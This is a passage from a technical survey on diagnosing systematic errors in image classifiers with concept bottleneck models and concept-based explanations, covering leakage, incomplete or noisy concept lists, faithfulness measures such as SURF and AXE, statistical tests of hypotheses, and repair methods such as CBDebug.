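Raman and colleagues found that many models in practical use fail these tests, sometimes even on data without a misleading shortcut. They attribute this to encoders that cannot always tell concepts apart. Sinha and Zhang report that the models still gave values for concepts that the mask completely hid. They also describe an earlier study by Margeloiu and colleagues, in which saliency maps for single concepts covered irrelevant areas such as the background.

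Predicting a concept that is hidden in the image can be reasonable. A person who sees only a duck's head would also guess that it has webbed feet. But a guess from context cannot explain why the model failed on a bird in an unusual context.

The tests have weaknesses too. The first can produce images unlike any photograph. The second compares images that differ in how the feet look as well as in their backgrounds, so it also penalises an encoder that misses feet only in dim light. The third requires the location of every concept, and a patch of constant colour may itself cause the encoder to make mistakes. None of the tests suits a concept such as "medium size", because a bird's surroundings are legitimate evidence of its size.

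One remedy is to label only the concepts visible in each photograph, so that training doesn't reward the encoder for predicting concepts that the image doesn't show. Another is to add training images in which the concept appears without the cue.

### Concepts missing from the list

If the concept list omits the real cause of an error, an explanation can include only the concepts that remain. Abid and colleagues tested this with their counterfactual method, which searches for concept changes that would correct a label. For each of their 20 networks with a planted correlation, they removed the planted concept from the list and reran the method on 50 errors. The table shows four of the results.

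| Planted correlation | Highest-ranked remaining concepts |
|---|---|
| Cats with keyboards | Cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
| Bears with chairs | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Dogs with snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephants with buildings | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues conclude that the substitutes hint at the missing concept in almost all cases, but the hints are much easier to see for someone who already knows what that concept is. "Computer" suggests a keyboard, but three of the five substitutes for snow are vehicles or parts of vehicles. A developer could reasonably conclude from them that the network associates dogs with traffic.

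In a bottleneck model, a missing concept can also cause leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the label is "yes" if at least two of the properties are. They then trained a joint model with only two of the properties as concepts. The true values of two properties determine the label only if they agree, so a label predictor using only those values could be right at most 75% of the time. (The paper gives this limit as about 83%, but its own network reached exactly 75%.) The joint model was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing property, with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. An analyst would therefore attribute the third property's effect to the two listed concepts.

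When the concept list is incomplete, a model that cannot leak information makes errors instead. *Measuring What Matters* shows this with synthetic robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. The foot, one of the relevant parts, comes in ten shapes, each either pointed or flat. The incomplete list names only the six shapes in the training data, and 40% of the test robots have one of the other four.

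| Concept list | Familiar feet | Unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 91% |
| Incomplete | 92% | 77% |

These are the accuracies of a plain bottleneck model after every concept has been corrected. The robots with unfamiliar feet form an error slice, and all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent for each of them. Every robot has some kind of foot, so the concept list must be missing at least one type.

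The benchmark's creators knew which concept was missing, so they could trace why three more flexible designs did not make up for it. CEM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, encoded the unfamiliar feet in a form that the model had not learned to use. A classifier trained on robots with these feet recovered their foot shape from the numbers with 99% accuracy, while one trained only on familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%. ECBM, which uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and labels, became 8 percentage points more accurate when retrained without the concepts, because learning an incomplete list of concepts had made its encoding less informative. Correcting ProbCBM's concept predictions had little effect and discarded information from the image.

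Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to detect such gaps:

I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

This score is the share of the available information about the label Y that the concepts C contain without the image X. To estimate it, they let the model learn extra, unnamed concepts and measure how much these improve its predictions. A score below 1 shows that the listed concepts leave out some information, but doesn't identify what is missing. Even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the list will be complete for new data. The six listed shapes cover every foot in the robots' training data, so the list would look complete until robots with other foot shapes arrived.

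### Noisy and machine-made concept labels

When an analyst checks predicted concepts against annotators' labels, errors in the labels can look like errors by the encoder. Suppose the encoder is wrong about a concept in 5% of images, and the annotators are independently wrong in another 5%. The two then disagree in about 9.5% of images, and in half of these the encoder is right and the annotators are wrong.

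This kind of noise is common. *Measuring What Matters* examined the ten datasets most used to develop bottleneck models and found annotator errors or uncertainty in six of them, including CelebA and the bird photographs.

Concept predictions can also mislead when their labels come from another model. Konforti and colleagues took the concept labels for MetaShift from CLIP, so the objection that text descriptions depend on an auxiliary model applies to their concept explanations too. If CLIP mistakes a patio for a living room, an encoder trained on its labels may make the same mistake, and the explanation would then mark the concept as correctly predicted.

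The robot benchmark shows how much machine-made concepts can affect a model. The table gives the accuracy of the benchmark's plain bottleneck models before and after the researchers replaced each uncertain concept prediction with its ground-truth value.

| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list, correct labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete list, correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
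| Incomplete list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With correct training labels, the corrections helped. With labels from CLIP, they left the model little better than a coin toss. (The two models with machine-made concepts have a different design, so the first column is not a strict comparison.)

To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's concept predictions. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted present or absent, but accuracy on the machine-made lists still fell by a similar amount. The models had relied on leakage, and any intervention destroyed the leaked information.

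The same control would improve the true-concept test. An analyst can first replace the model's concept predictions with their rounded values, and then with the true values. Any label changes at the first step are due to leakage, and only further changes at the second step indicate misread concepts.

The benchmark also compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, which each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the plain bottleneck model 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's gave it only 11%. The expert was 80% accurate on every concept, but the language model did no better than chance on whether a robot has knees, the concept that needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A labeller's average accuracy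 is therefore a poor guide to whether its labels suit a particular diagnosis.

A relevant concept can also disappear from an explanation. The encoder could not detect the robots' knees either, so forcing the label predictor to ignore them made the model more accurate before any corrections. But the benefit of correcting every concept then fell from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2. Because knees no longer affected the label, an explanation would leave them out, even though they help determine a robot's type.

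Even with perfect labels, a wrong concept in a misclassified image may have nothing to do with the error. If a model predicts m concepts and gets each one wrong independently at a rate ε, the share of images with at least one wrong concept is

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

If a model predicts 116 concepts and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others, it has a 69% chance of getting at least one wrong on a given image. Many of these errors may not affect the label. In the bird experiment by Havasi and colleagues, the sequential soft model got every concept right on 46.1% of photographs but the species right on 73.9%, so it labeled at least 27.8% of the photographs correctly despite getting a concept wrong. Because a wrong concept can accompany a correct label, an analyst should check whether the concept is wrong more often in misclassified images than in correctly classified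 ones.

### Unfaithful explanations of ordinary networks

An ordinary network does not compute its label from named concepts, so an explanation in terms of concepts may not reflect its calculation at all. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that find concepts automatically in a network's activations. Each explanation consists of a few concepts per class and a number for the importance of each. Their measure, SURF, tries to reproduce the network's score for class i from the explanation alone:

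ŷ_i = Σ α_ik P_k(h).

Here P_k(h) is how strongly concept k is present in the activations h, and α_ik is its importance for the class. SURF then converts the scores into probabilities p̂ and compares them with the network's own probabilities p:

error = ½ Σ |p_i − p̂_i|,

averaged over the test images. The error is 0 if the explanation reproduces the network perfectly and 1 if the two have nothing in common.

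Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF by replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random numbers. Its error rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it didn't use them. Another trained a neural network to supply what the explanation left out, and one version of it gave the fully random explanation a better score than the perfect one.

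The table shows results for a network that recognises objects, with five concepts per class. The rank correlation measures how closely the explanation's ordering of all the classes matches the network's, where 1 means the orders are identical.

| Explanation | Error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
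| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Most of the methods reproduce the network's top class, so the large errors partly reflect wrong confidence. The low rank correlations are a more serious problem for diagnosing errors. To explain why a network labelled a landbird "waterbird", an analyst has to compare the two classes, and these explanations give little information about any class except the top one.

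Kumar and Ahuja suggest that concept predictions can mislead on misclassified images because most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class. The concepts for "waterbird" would come only from waterbirds, so they may poorly describe the activations of a landbird misclassified as one.

SURF covers only a network's last layer, and the study did not include methods that start from a prepared list of concepts, such as the one by Abid and colleagues. A bottleneck model passes this kind of test automatically because its explanation is part of its calculation. It can still have leakage or rely on borrowed cues, which SURF does not detect because it compares numbers without checking what the concepts mean.

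### The choice of images and the number of concepts

Methods that use a prepared list of concepts need images labelled with those concepts, and the choice of images can change the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier using two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

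The concept activation vectors also differed. For 32 concepts in both collections, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each vector detected its concept fairly well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but few such collections exist.

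They also question whether networks recognise a scene through the concepts in the explanation. A linear classifier trained on another network's features learned "bathroom" more easily than "toilet", "shower" or any of the other three main concepts in the explanation for that scene. The median score, where higher means easier to learn, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. This makes it less plausible that the network being explained first detects a toilet and then infers a bathroom, but doesn't rule it out, because the features came from a different network.

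People can use only a limited number of concepts. In one study, 125 participants marked which concepts were present in a photograph and then guessed which of four labels the model had given it.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Model's label guessed correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
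| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants took longer when shown more concepts, but their guesses did not improve, and even with eight concepts they overlooked more than a quarter of those present. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. CB-SLICE lists five keywords for each slice, which is well within this limit. But an analyst supplying the true concepts for the Waterbirds model by hand would have to judge 116 for every image.

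## How can an explanation be tested when the true cause is unknown?

In many of the tests described so far, someone had planted the cause of the errors. An ordinary error has no known correct explanation to compare with. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people who had the true explanation would not need a method to produce one. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) makes the same point about importance scores, since a model would not be a black box if people could read the true scores off it.

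A concept bottleneck model is a partial exception. The analyst knows exactly how the label follows from the concept values and can test any claim about that step with an intervention. But the step from the image to the concept values is as opaque as in any other network.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation looks reasonable to a person, while a faithful one reflects what the model computed. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, report repeated warnings against confusing the two. Suppose a method uses the concept "radiator" to explain why a dog image was mislabelled. We can't tell from the explanation alone whether the network learned to rely on radiators or the method produced a meaningless answer.

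Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and shows that it also affects numerical tests. In one example, an explanation marks a bird's body as important, but the network still predicts a bird after the tester blanks out the body. The explanation may still be right, although the tester would normally conclude that it was wrong. The network was never trained on images of birds with blank bodies, so its prediction may be unreliable.

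People can also easily accept an explanation because it matches what they expected. Researchers have often judged heatmaps by how well they cover the object in the picture. Mucsányi and colleagues object that this test compares the map with the image and the label, but not with the model. If the network relied on the background, a faithful map would miss the object and score poorly. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence, and one in five included a user study.

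One quick check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned, though one that does change may still be wrong. Guided Backpropagation fails this check because its maps still show the outline of the bird. An analyst could also apply the check to concepts. If "snow" ranks just as high for a randomised network, its rank is little evidence of what the trained network uses.

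### Turning an explanation into a claim

A list such as "lake, medium size" can be tested only if it has a definite meaning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One measure, sufficiency, is the drop in the model's score when only the features named in the explanation are kept, and a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when those features are removed, and a large drop is good.

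In an invented example of how they can disagree, a model labels a landbird "waterbird" after predicting a lake, a medium size and a long neck.

| Concepts left in place | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Lake | 0.6 |
| Medium size | 0.3 |
| Lake and long neck | 0.6 |
| Medium size and long neck | 0.8 |

Keeping only the lake loses 0.3, while keeping only the size loses 0.6, so "lake" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the lake loses 0.1, while removing the size loses 0.3, so "medium size" is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, but they concern different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of which claim to test should depend on the explanation's purpose. A developer deciding which concept mistake to correct needs to know what the label depends on.

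Explaining a systematic error also requires a claim about a group, for example that the model mislabels landbirds with these concept values more often than other landbirds. The claim has to be specific, because a vague one such as "The model fails on difficult images" would pass almost any test but be of no use. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a benchmark that treats each explanation as a hypothesis about the model's behaviour and tests it on unseen cases. It notes that the tests may be easier for an explanation containing a few simple statements than for one that describes a broader pattern.

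### What planted errors settle

When researchers plant an error, they know which images belong to the affected group, so they can measure how well a method recovers that group. They still don't know why the model fails on those images. The model may not have learned the planted correlation, as Nam and colleagues found when they trained a network to name the colour of digits. In that case, an explanation that leaves out the planted attribute is correct, even though it disagrees with the supposed ground truth.

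The model may also fail on the planted group for a reason other than the planted attribute, the background. Konforti and colleagues found mistakes in the encoder's size predictions. If these mistakes cause most of the errors on landbirds in front of water, "medium size" is a better explanation than "water", but anyone grading explanations against the planted attribute would mark "medium size" as wrong.

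Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on simple models that people can read, such as linear ones. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, criticize this approach too, because researchers usually treat the model's weights as the correct explanation for every input, although the reasons for a prediction can differ between inputs. Several common measures also compare only the order of the features, so they would give an explanation the same score whether two features' weights were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

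Newly discovered slices have no target of any kind against which to test an explanation. Konforti and colleagues say this makes numerical comparison with other methods difficult, and they judge such slices only qualitatively. The misread threes in MNIST-Sum are one of these slices. Their explanation is convincing because anyone can check it by looking at the digits, but few errors in photographs are as easy to check this way.

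### How often people explain real errors correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested people's explanations of errors that nobody had planted. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and counted as errors the photographs in which it missed one of five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm that uses the network's activations, each produced four slices for each kind of object. For comparison, the researchers added four groups of randomly chosen errors for each kind.

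Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups, with 20 images per group. For each group, they described where the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fit the description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find images that resembled the description and selected up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical images of the object. They found the required minimum of 15 images for 136 hypotheses. The first column of results shows how many of these hypotheses were correct, and the other two show how many were correct when the researchers chose the images differently.

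| Source of the group | Main check | Compared with all images of the object | Different search for fitting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 136 results are not independent, because three people saw each group and each person wrote 12 hypotheses. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published standard errors of 7 to 8 points.

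The choice of images mattered because CLIP tends to return pictures that show the object clearly. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical images but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Comparing with all images therefore lowered the baseline, and fewer hypotheses passed. For the last column, the researchers searched for images that matched the description better than they matched the object's name alone. These images were harder, so more hypotheses passed. Domino stayed ahead under every method, but the same hypothesis could pass under one and fail under another.

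Descriptions that fitted their slice better were no more likely to be correct. For the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between fit and correctness was only 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses the broccoli in 60 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and 30% is also its average miss rate for broccoli. An algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of those 60 failures. The description "broccoli on pizza" would then fit every image in the slice, even though the network misses broccoli no more often on pizza than elsewhere. CB-SLICE carries the same risk because it groups only misclassified images.

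The participants also disagreed with each other. All three viewers gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Keywords from a fixed list of concepts would avoid this disagreement, but they could still be wrong. The study did not include concept explanations.

One participant wanted to look up more images while writing a hypothesis, to see how good it was. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that lets experts do this by creating new slices with text or image queries. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such tools should also search for images that contradict a hypothesis, since people tend to seek confirmation.

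### Three tests, from weakest to strongest

An analyst can test an explanation of a systematic error without knowing the true cause. The following tests are in order of how much they reveal about the cause:

1. Do errors become more frequent on new inputs that fit the explanation?
2. Do errors become less frequent on inputs that are similar in other ways but lack the property?
3. Does the output change when someone changes the property in the input and leaves everything else alone?

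For the first test, the analyst has to allow for chance. If the accuracy is p₁ on n₁ images that fit the explanation and p₂ on n₂ comparison images, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The true gap lies within about two standard errors of the measured gap in 95% of cases. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with an accuracy of 33% on images that fit the explanation and 70% overall, a gap of 37 points. The table shows how precise this measurement would be with 100 comparison images.

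| Fitting images | Standard error | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 points | 12 to 62 points |
| 40 | 9 points | 20 to 54 points |
| 150 | 6 points | 25 to 49 points |

Fifteen images are enough to show that the network does worse on this group, but not that the gap exceeds 20 points. Smaller gaps are harder to confirm. If accuracy on 15 images that fit the explanation were 50%, the range for the gap would run from −7 to 47 points, so the group might be no harder than average.

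A wrong explanation can also pass by luck. If the classifier's true accuracy is 70% both on images that fit the explanation and on images that don't, the measured gap will exceed 20 points in about 6% of tests with 15 fitting images and about 1% of tests with 40. An analyst who tests a hundred wrong explanations on 15 fitting images each should expect about six to pass.

The second test rules out some alternative causes. In the instructions for their study, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that finds 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. The absence of people may not be what causes the model to miss more rackets, because rackets without players may more often be indoors, partly hidden or lying on the floor. A fairer comparison would use rackets in similar places and positions, with and without people.

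Concept labels make this kind of matching easier. Konforti and colleagues' jointly trained model mislabelled about 30 of the 155 landbirds shown against water. To use an invented split, suppose the encoder had predicted "medium size" for 40 of these birds, and the model had mislabelled 22 of those 40 and 8 of the other 115. The error rates would be 55% and 7%, a gap of 48 points with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 64. Water alone could not explain the gap, because every bird is in front of water. Poor light could still explain it, unless the analyst also matched the images by brightness.

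The third test deals with causes that nobody thought to match. In a bottleneck model, intervening on "medium size" tests only the second half of the path, from the concept value to the label. To test the first half, the analyst must change the image. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes such a test for two kinds of concept model, one based on image segmentation and the other on a vision-language model. The test alters the parts of an image that belong to a concept and measures how the model's response for that concept changes. The strength of this link depended strongly on the concept, so a good result for one concept does not guarantee a good result for another.

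An edit can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an example in which researchers covered patches of a flatworm photograph. A standard network then labelled it "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", apparently because of the pattern of the patches. It made such mistakes whether the researchers covered important, unimportant or random patches.

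A control edit helps separate the effect of removing the water from the effect of the editing itself. Suppose an analyst cuts 40 mislabelled landbirds out of lake photos and pastes them onto a forest background, and the model then labels 24 of them correctly. If it also labels 10 correctly when the analyst pastes the birds onto a different lake, removing the water accounts for at most about 14 of the corrections. The analyst should also try the reverse, pasting correctly labelled landbirds from a forest onto a lake to see whether the model starts to mislabel them.

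Some concepts are hard to change in isolation. For example, enlarging a bird also covers more of the background. For such a concept, the analyst may have to rely on the first two tests, or check whether a repair based on the explanation removes the errors.

### Testing many hypotheses automatically

GH-ESD, the method by Zhang et al., automates a version of the first test for object detectors. A language model hypothesizes likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", from a description of the task. The program also collects captions of image regions and combines recurring attributes into further hypotheses. The language model's hypotheses can be tested fairly because they do not depend on the images used in the test.

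To rate how well an object fits a hypothesis, the program takes a vision-language model's scores for the answers "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and computes

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, for example, c is 0.88. The program keeps the objects with c above 0.5 and sorts them by c. It then moves a window along the sorted list and fits a line relating the error rate to c in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points when c rises by 0.1.

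Choosing the steepest line makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass by chance, especially in small windows. For example, if five objects have c from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector misses only the two with the highest c, the slope is 30, far above the threshold, even though five objects are very little evidence. The method allows windows this small, so its reliability depends on using larger ones.

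Zhang et al. also tried a stricter version that requires a statistically significant positive correlation of at least 0.5 between errors and c across the ranking. Its results remained stable after correction for multiple testing. It scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.77 for the slope version. On average, the slope version scored only 3.7% higher than accepting every group whose error rate exceeds a threshold. Its main advantage over that simpler rule is that it depends less on the choice of threshold.

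The data for these tests came from real failures. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 images and agreed on 42 descriptions of error groups. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions. Using real failures avoids the artificial correlations of Waterbirds, but the researchers' descriptions are still hypotheses about what the errors share. Zhang et al. also replaced the models' predictions on all other objects with correct ones, so no method could find a failure that the researchers had missed.

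For the detectors, GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses. About 74% of them matched an expert description, and together they covered 90% of the descriptions. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71% of the descriptions. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro decided what counted as a match, and GH-ESD used the same language model to write its hypotheses, so the matching may have been biased towards GH-ESD's wording.

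An error rate that rises with the strength of a concept is better evidence than a difference between two groups, but it does not identify the cause. If darkness causes the errors, they may still become more common as images look more like forests. The analyst would therefore need the second or third test.

### Judging explanations by how well they predict the model

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to compare explanations without ground truth. It applies to explanations that rank the entries in a table by importance, such as a patient's blood glucose and weight in a model that predicts diabetes. They argue that a good measure should take account of both the individual input and the model, and should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They therefore object to tests that alter the input, since changing one entry in a patient's record can produce a patient who could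 not exist.

AXE therefore uses only real records:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for one patient.
2. Find the k patients who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these k patients to guess its prediction for the first patient.
4. Repeat this for every patient and report how often the guess is right.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts "yes" if the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. The data form four equal clouds, one for each combination of positive and negative values. If the explanation is the first feature, the nearest neighbours all have the same prediction, and the AXE score is about 1. If it is the second feature, about half of the neighbours have the opposite prediction, and the score is about 0.5.

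The researchers then tested AXE on models deliberately designed to hide their use of sex or race in decisions about credit or crime. These models behaved differently on artificial inputs, so SHAP and LIME, which both alter inputs, identified a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the misleading one in all ten comparisons, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 for the correct explanations and 0.68 to 0.77 for the misleading ones. Two measures that alter the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten comparisons.

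AXE is fairly easy to apply to concepts but does not suit heatmaps, because concepts, unlike pixels, keep the same meaning across images. It could treat a text description as a single feature that an image either has or lacks.

However, AXE would need a change to test explanations of errors. Suppose the explanation for a mislabelled landbird is "medium size, lake". With rounded concept values, AXE would in effect collect the images with both concepts and count how many the model labelled "waterbird". Nearly all birds with that combination in Waterbirds are waterbirds, and the model labels most waterbirds correctly. The explanation would therefore score highly because it accounts for the label, even if it didn't explain the error. The analyst could instead compare only landbirds and use the neighbours to predict whether the model was wrong. AXE would then be close to the first of the three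 tests.

Leakage would also distort the score. If the value for "wings" reveals the label, as in the earlier example, AXE would give "wings" a high score even though every bird has wings. Using true concept labels or rounded predictions would prevent this mistake.

AXE also cannot distinguish a concept that the model uses from one that always accompanies it. If every lake in the data has reeds, "lake" and "reeds" get the same score. To find out which one the model uses, the analyst must find or make a picture of a lake without reeds. This problem did not arise in the tests with disguised models, because the harmless features predicted the models' decisions poorly.

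AXE is based on the idea that a good explanation helps people predict what a model will do, which is hard to achieve when the model makes errors. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people studied heatmaps for ImageNet photographs, half of them misclassified, and then predicted the network's output on new photographs. None of the heatmap methods helped them do this. Across the experiment's three tasks, methods with better faithfulness scores were not consistently more useful to people, and in two tasks they were less useful.

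## Does the diagnosis lead to a repair that works?

Developers usually diagnose an error so that they can fix it. Trying the fix also tests the diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis should lead to a fix that works. But a fix can also work when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The right repair depends on which part of a concept bottleneck model fails.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Example from MNIST-Sum |
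|---|---|---|
| The encoder misreads a concept | Add varied examples of the concept | Threes in many styles of handwriting |
| The label predictor has rarely seen a combination of concepts | Add examples of the combination | More pairs of twos |
| The label predictor relies on an irrelevant concept | Remove the concept and retrain | Removing "red" |

A developer may not need new images to add examples of a combination. They could retrain only the label predictor, using extra copies of the concept list "2 on the left, 2 on the right" with the label 4.

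*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) automates a version of the first repair by creating new training samples for each rare concept until the concept is common enough. If the encoder fails only on unusual examples of a concept, the new samples also need to be varied.

Some errors involve both parts of the model, such as when the encoder predicts that a small landbird on a lake is medium-sized. New photographs of small landbirds on lakes would help the encoder predict size and would also give the label predictor examples of landbirds on lakes. This repair could work whichever part was at fault, so the developer could retrain one part at a time to find out which it was.

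Konforti and colleagues leave repair to future work, so their experiments do not show whether CB-SLICE's keywords lead to better repairs than other descriptions.

### Removing unwanted concepts and retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* presents CBDebug, a method for models that rely on irrelevant concepts. It has five steps:

1. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks those that should not affect the label, such as "beach" for birds. The program removes them from the label predictor.
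2. The program records how strongly each marked concept is present in every training image.
3. It gives more weight to images that go against the unwanted correlation, such as waterbirds in a forest.
4. It adds marked concepts to some of the other images. For example, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

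To find the weights, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels, so that "beach" no longer goes with "waterbird". It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that an image's marked concepts and label come from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird in a forest is more typical of the shuffled copy. If its η is 0.9, its weight is 9. If a waterbird on a beach has an η of 0.4, its weight is 0.67.

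The weights make it harder for the model to infer a removed concept from the others. If "lake" is removed, the model could still use concepts that tend to accompany lakes, but these help less when the background predicts the label less well. For one participant's choices on Waterbirds, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for those on water. This raises the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to nearly 40% in the weighted data. About 88% of landbirds are still on land, so the weights weaken the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it.

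Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in PIP-Net, which uses unnamed image patches, and in a post-hoc model, which uses CLIP to score named concepts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
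| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug gained between 5 and 26 percentage points. The largest gain is the least certain, because the 51.9% result used to calculate it had a standard deviation of 16 points.

Removal alone made the post-hoc models worse. These models used only about 10 to 30 concepts and may have relied on the background so heavily that they had learned little about the birds. Ordinary retraining reintroduced the background through new concepts such as "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, the top concepts for both classes described birds. But two of the top landbird concepts were "olive upper tail" and "olive crown", and green leaves might still raise CLIP's scores for these.

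By contrast, *CHOQOLATE* (2026) found that removal alone worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Removing the spurious concepts after training was about as good as leaving them out from the start, and both greatly improved on the biased model. The results may differ because the models had learned different amounts about the birds. Incomplete lists of spurious concepts are probably not the reason. *CHOQOLATE* took its list from the datasets' definitions, whereas the students may have missed some concepts. But when a language model did the marking, it removed more concepts than the students did, and removal alone left the post-hoc model with a worst-group accuracy of 2.5% on Waterbirds.

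A different label predictor can also reduce the use of stand-in concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) added irrelevant concepts that carried information from relevant ones. On Waterbirds, with a limit of five concepts, these made up 78% of the concepts selected by an ordinary linear predictor and none of those selected by the new one. The paper's guarantee covers only concepts that are redundant given the rest of the list. If someone removes "lake", a concept that carries information about the lake is no longer redundant, so the predictor might keep it.

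When a language model marked the concepts to remove, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Because CBDebug removes a marked concept for every class, it does not suit concepts that are misleading for one class but relevant to another.

### Finding and blending concepts automatically

CBDebug takes its bank of concept images from DISC, an earlier method presented in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). DISC repairs ordinary networks without anyone having to mark individual concepts. It uses 224 concepts, each with 200 generated images and a concept activation vector.

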